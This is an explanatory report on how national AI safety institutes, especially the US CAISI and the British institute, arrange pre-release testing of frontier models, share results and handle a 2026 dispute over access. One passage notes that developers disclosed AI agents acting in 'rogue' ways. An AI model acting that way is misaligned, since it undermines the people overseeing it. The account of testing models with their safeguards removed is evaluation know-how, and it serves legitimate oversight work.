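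NIST's summaries do not explain why only two members took part, but secrecy and limited time are likely reasons. A developer has to trust every institute that gets early access with a valuable commercial secret, and give each one technical help in the short time before a launch. If ten institutes each tested the model for a week, one after another, the launch could slip by more than two months. If they all tested it at once, the developer would have to support ten teams.

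Governments also have secrets to protect. UK AISI had developed 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately, and these would lose their value if they circulated widely. Intelligence agency specialists may be unable to discuss their reasoning with nine foreign institutes.

Sharing results instead of models would avoid some of these problems. When Scale AI announced its partnership with US AISI, it said developers could test a model once and share the results with the network's institutes "if desired". This was close to Kelly's aim of sparing companies repeated tests, but each developer would decide what the members saw. The announcement gives no example of a developer that had agreed to share anything.

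*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. In principle, such methods could eventually let an institute run a private test on a private model without handing over the questions or receiving the model.

### The technology deals of autumn 2025

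The Trump administration signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with three other members of the network in 2025: Britain on 18 September, Japan on 28 October, and South Korea that same week. Each deal covers several technologies, such as quantum computing and 6G, and includes a clause linking CAISI to the partner's AI institute.

In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, the two sides say they intend to advance their institutes' partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would work towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models. They would also exchange staff and study what the most advanced models can do.

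The Japanese clause is similar but leaves out staff exchanges and emphasizes business more. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the governments plan to "refocus" their institutes' partnership on promoting AI innovation. They want to better understand advanced models and the use of AI in particular industries, to "drive continued AI adoption". For South Korea, the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) describes a refocusing on "metrology and standards innovation".

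The British and Japanese texts are not legally binding, provide no money and allow either side to withdraw. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes the Korean memorandum as non-binding too. The British deal would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a broader economic agreement, so a trade dispute could hold up cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes.

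The British and Japanese texts contain no promise to share unreleased models or test results, and neither mentions the network. In *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025), Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, said that such deals could lead to significant collaboration with enough support, but that tangible results might take years. The State Department had closed the office that negotiated and oversaw scientific agreements. But in February 2026 the United States and South Korea agreed to set up a working group to carry out their memorandum, Asia Business Daily (2026) reported.

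The deals show that the administration preferred bilateral diplomacy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the Japanese and Korean deals, said in Japan that the United States rejected "global governance of AI innovation" and sought bilateral agreements instead. He repeated the point in New Delhi four months later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and complained that too many international forums had "a general atmosphere of fear". His example was a United Nations dialogue, and he did not mention the network. His objection to global governance applies poorly to the network, which cannot govern anyone. NIST confirmed that month that CAISI was still taking part in it.

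In the same speech, Kratsios announced an industry-led American initiative on standards for AI agents. The network plans to write its own guidance on testing agents, so the initiative could give CAISI another chance to shape what the members publish.

In these deals, the United States put measurement at the centre of its work with Britain, Japan and South Korea one to three months before all ten members of the network adopted the new name, "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". This fits the view that the United States influenced the name, but the other three countries had accepted the same emphasis and may have wanted it for their own reasons.

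### CAISI's agreements with developers

US AISI made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the evaluations or say how many were done before release.

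Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A normal version might refuse a question about making a toxin, so the tester would learn only that the refusal worked. Without the safeguards, the tester learns whether the model can answer, and therefore what an attacker could gain by getting past them. Such a version would be dangerous if stolen, which gives developers another reason to limit how many institutes receive it.

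The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other federal agencies can take part, and they give CAISI feedback through TRAINS. NIST wrote that the agreements would help developers improve their products and help the government understand AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". In its announcement, NIST did not name any foreign institute or mention giving results to the network. CAISI may still share some findings privately with allies, but there is no public evidence of a regular arrangement.

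Microsoft planned to divide the work between direct agreements and the network. The American and British institutes would test its models under separate agreements, with the British one covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and the way chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft hoped to work with other institutes by sharing testing priorities and methods through the network.

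Other members have made their own arrangements with developers. The Korea Times (2026) reported that South Korea's institute signed a memorandum in June 2026 with OpenAI, which already had agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The two plan to develop a way of assessing safety that reflects Korean language and society. South Korea had good reason to want its own tests, because NIST did not report results by language for o1 and the network had found that safeguards could be weaker in Korean than in English.

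### The dispute over British access in 2026

News reports in September 2026 suggested that even Britain's access to American models depended on the US government. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Ross Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The British institute said in a letter that Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

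On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), reporting that American developers could again give the British institute early access without clashing with the White House.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that month that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included new models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But Narayan acknowledged in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

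The dispute came when concern about safety had grown, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their AI agents had behaved in unwanted or "rogue" ways. The Indian Express reported that the British institute was working with the US government and major developers to assess the latest models. The report did not mention the network, but one news report about British access is weak evidence of whether or how the network responded to the incidents.

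### Faster tests, and who depends on them

One reason to work in pairs is speed. Two institutes can agree on a plan quickly, and the American and British teams finished their tests before the developers launched their models, when the results were more useful than they would have been a few months later. The network's second exercise was much broader, with ten languages and several teams of reviewers, but it tested models that were already public.

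Small groups are probably also safer, because fewer people handle the model, the private test questions and any dangerous findings. A pair can still catch mistakes, because the institutes run different tests and compare their interpretations. A government can work in pairs and still be interested in the network. Britain, which coordinates the network, renewed a partnership with Canada in October 2026, under which the two institutes will share information about advanced AI's risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Law360 Canada's *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* reported that the Canadian and Korean institutes have also signed a memorandum.

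This arrangement disadvantages members outside the pair. After the 2024 tests, the United States published its biology results, but Britain did not. Kenya's officials could not repeat either test on the unreleased models, and could not have learned from the published results how the models behaved in Kiswahili. If CAISI finds a serious danger in one of its unpublished evaluations, other members have to hope it will warn them. They also have to trust its judgement of what is serious, even though Lutnick has told it to promote American technology and resist foreign regulation.

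The think tank IAPS proposed that the network's members decide what kinds of information to share and develop ways to share it. For example, they could agree to alert each other when a model becomes much better at helping amateurs attack computer networks, leaving out the test questions and the details of the attack. Such alerts would preserve most of the speed and secrecy of testing in pairs, but developers would have to allow them in their agreements, and CAISI would need permission to share anything from classified work.

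Without some arrangement of this kind, more partnerships between the other members will only partly reduce their dependence on the United States. Britain and Canada can exchange methods and staff freely, but they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. If the reports from September are right, the White House may also be able to block such a test.
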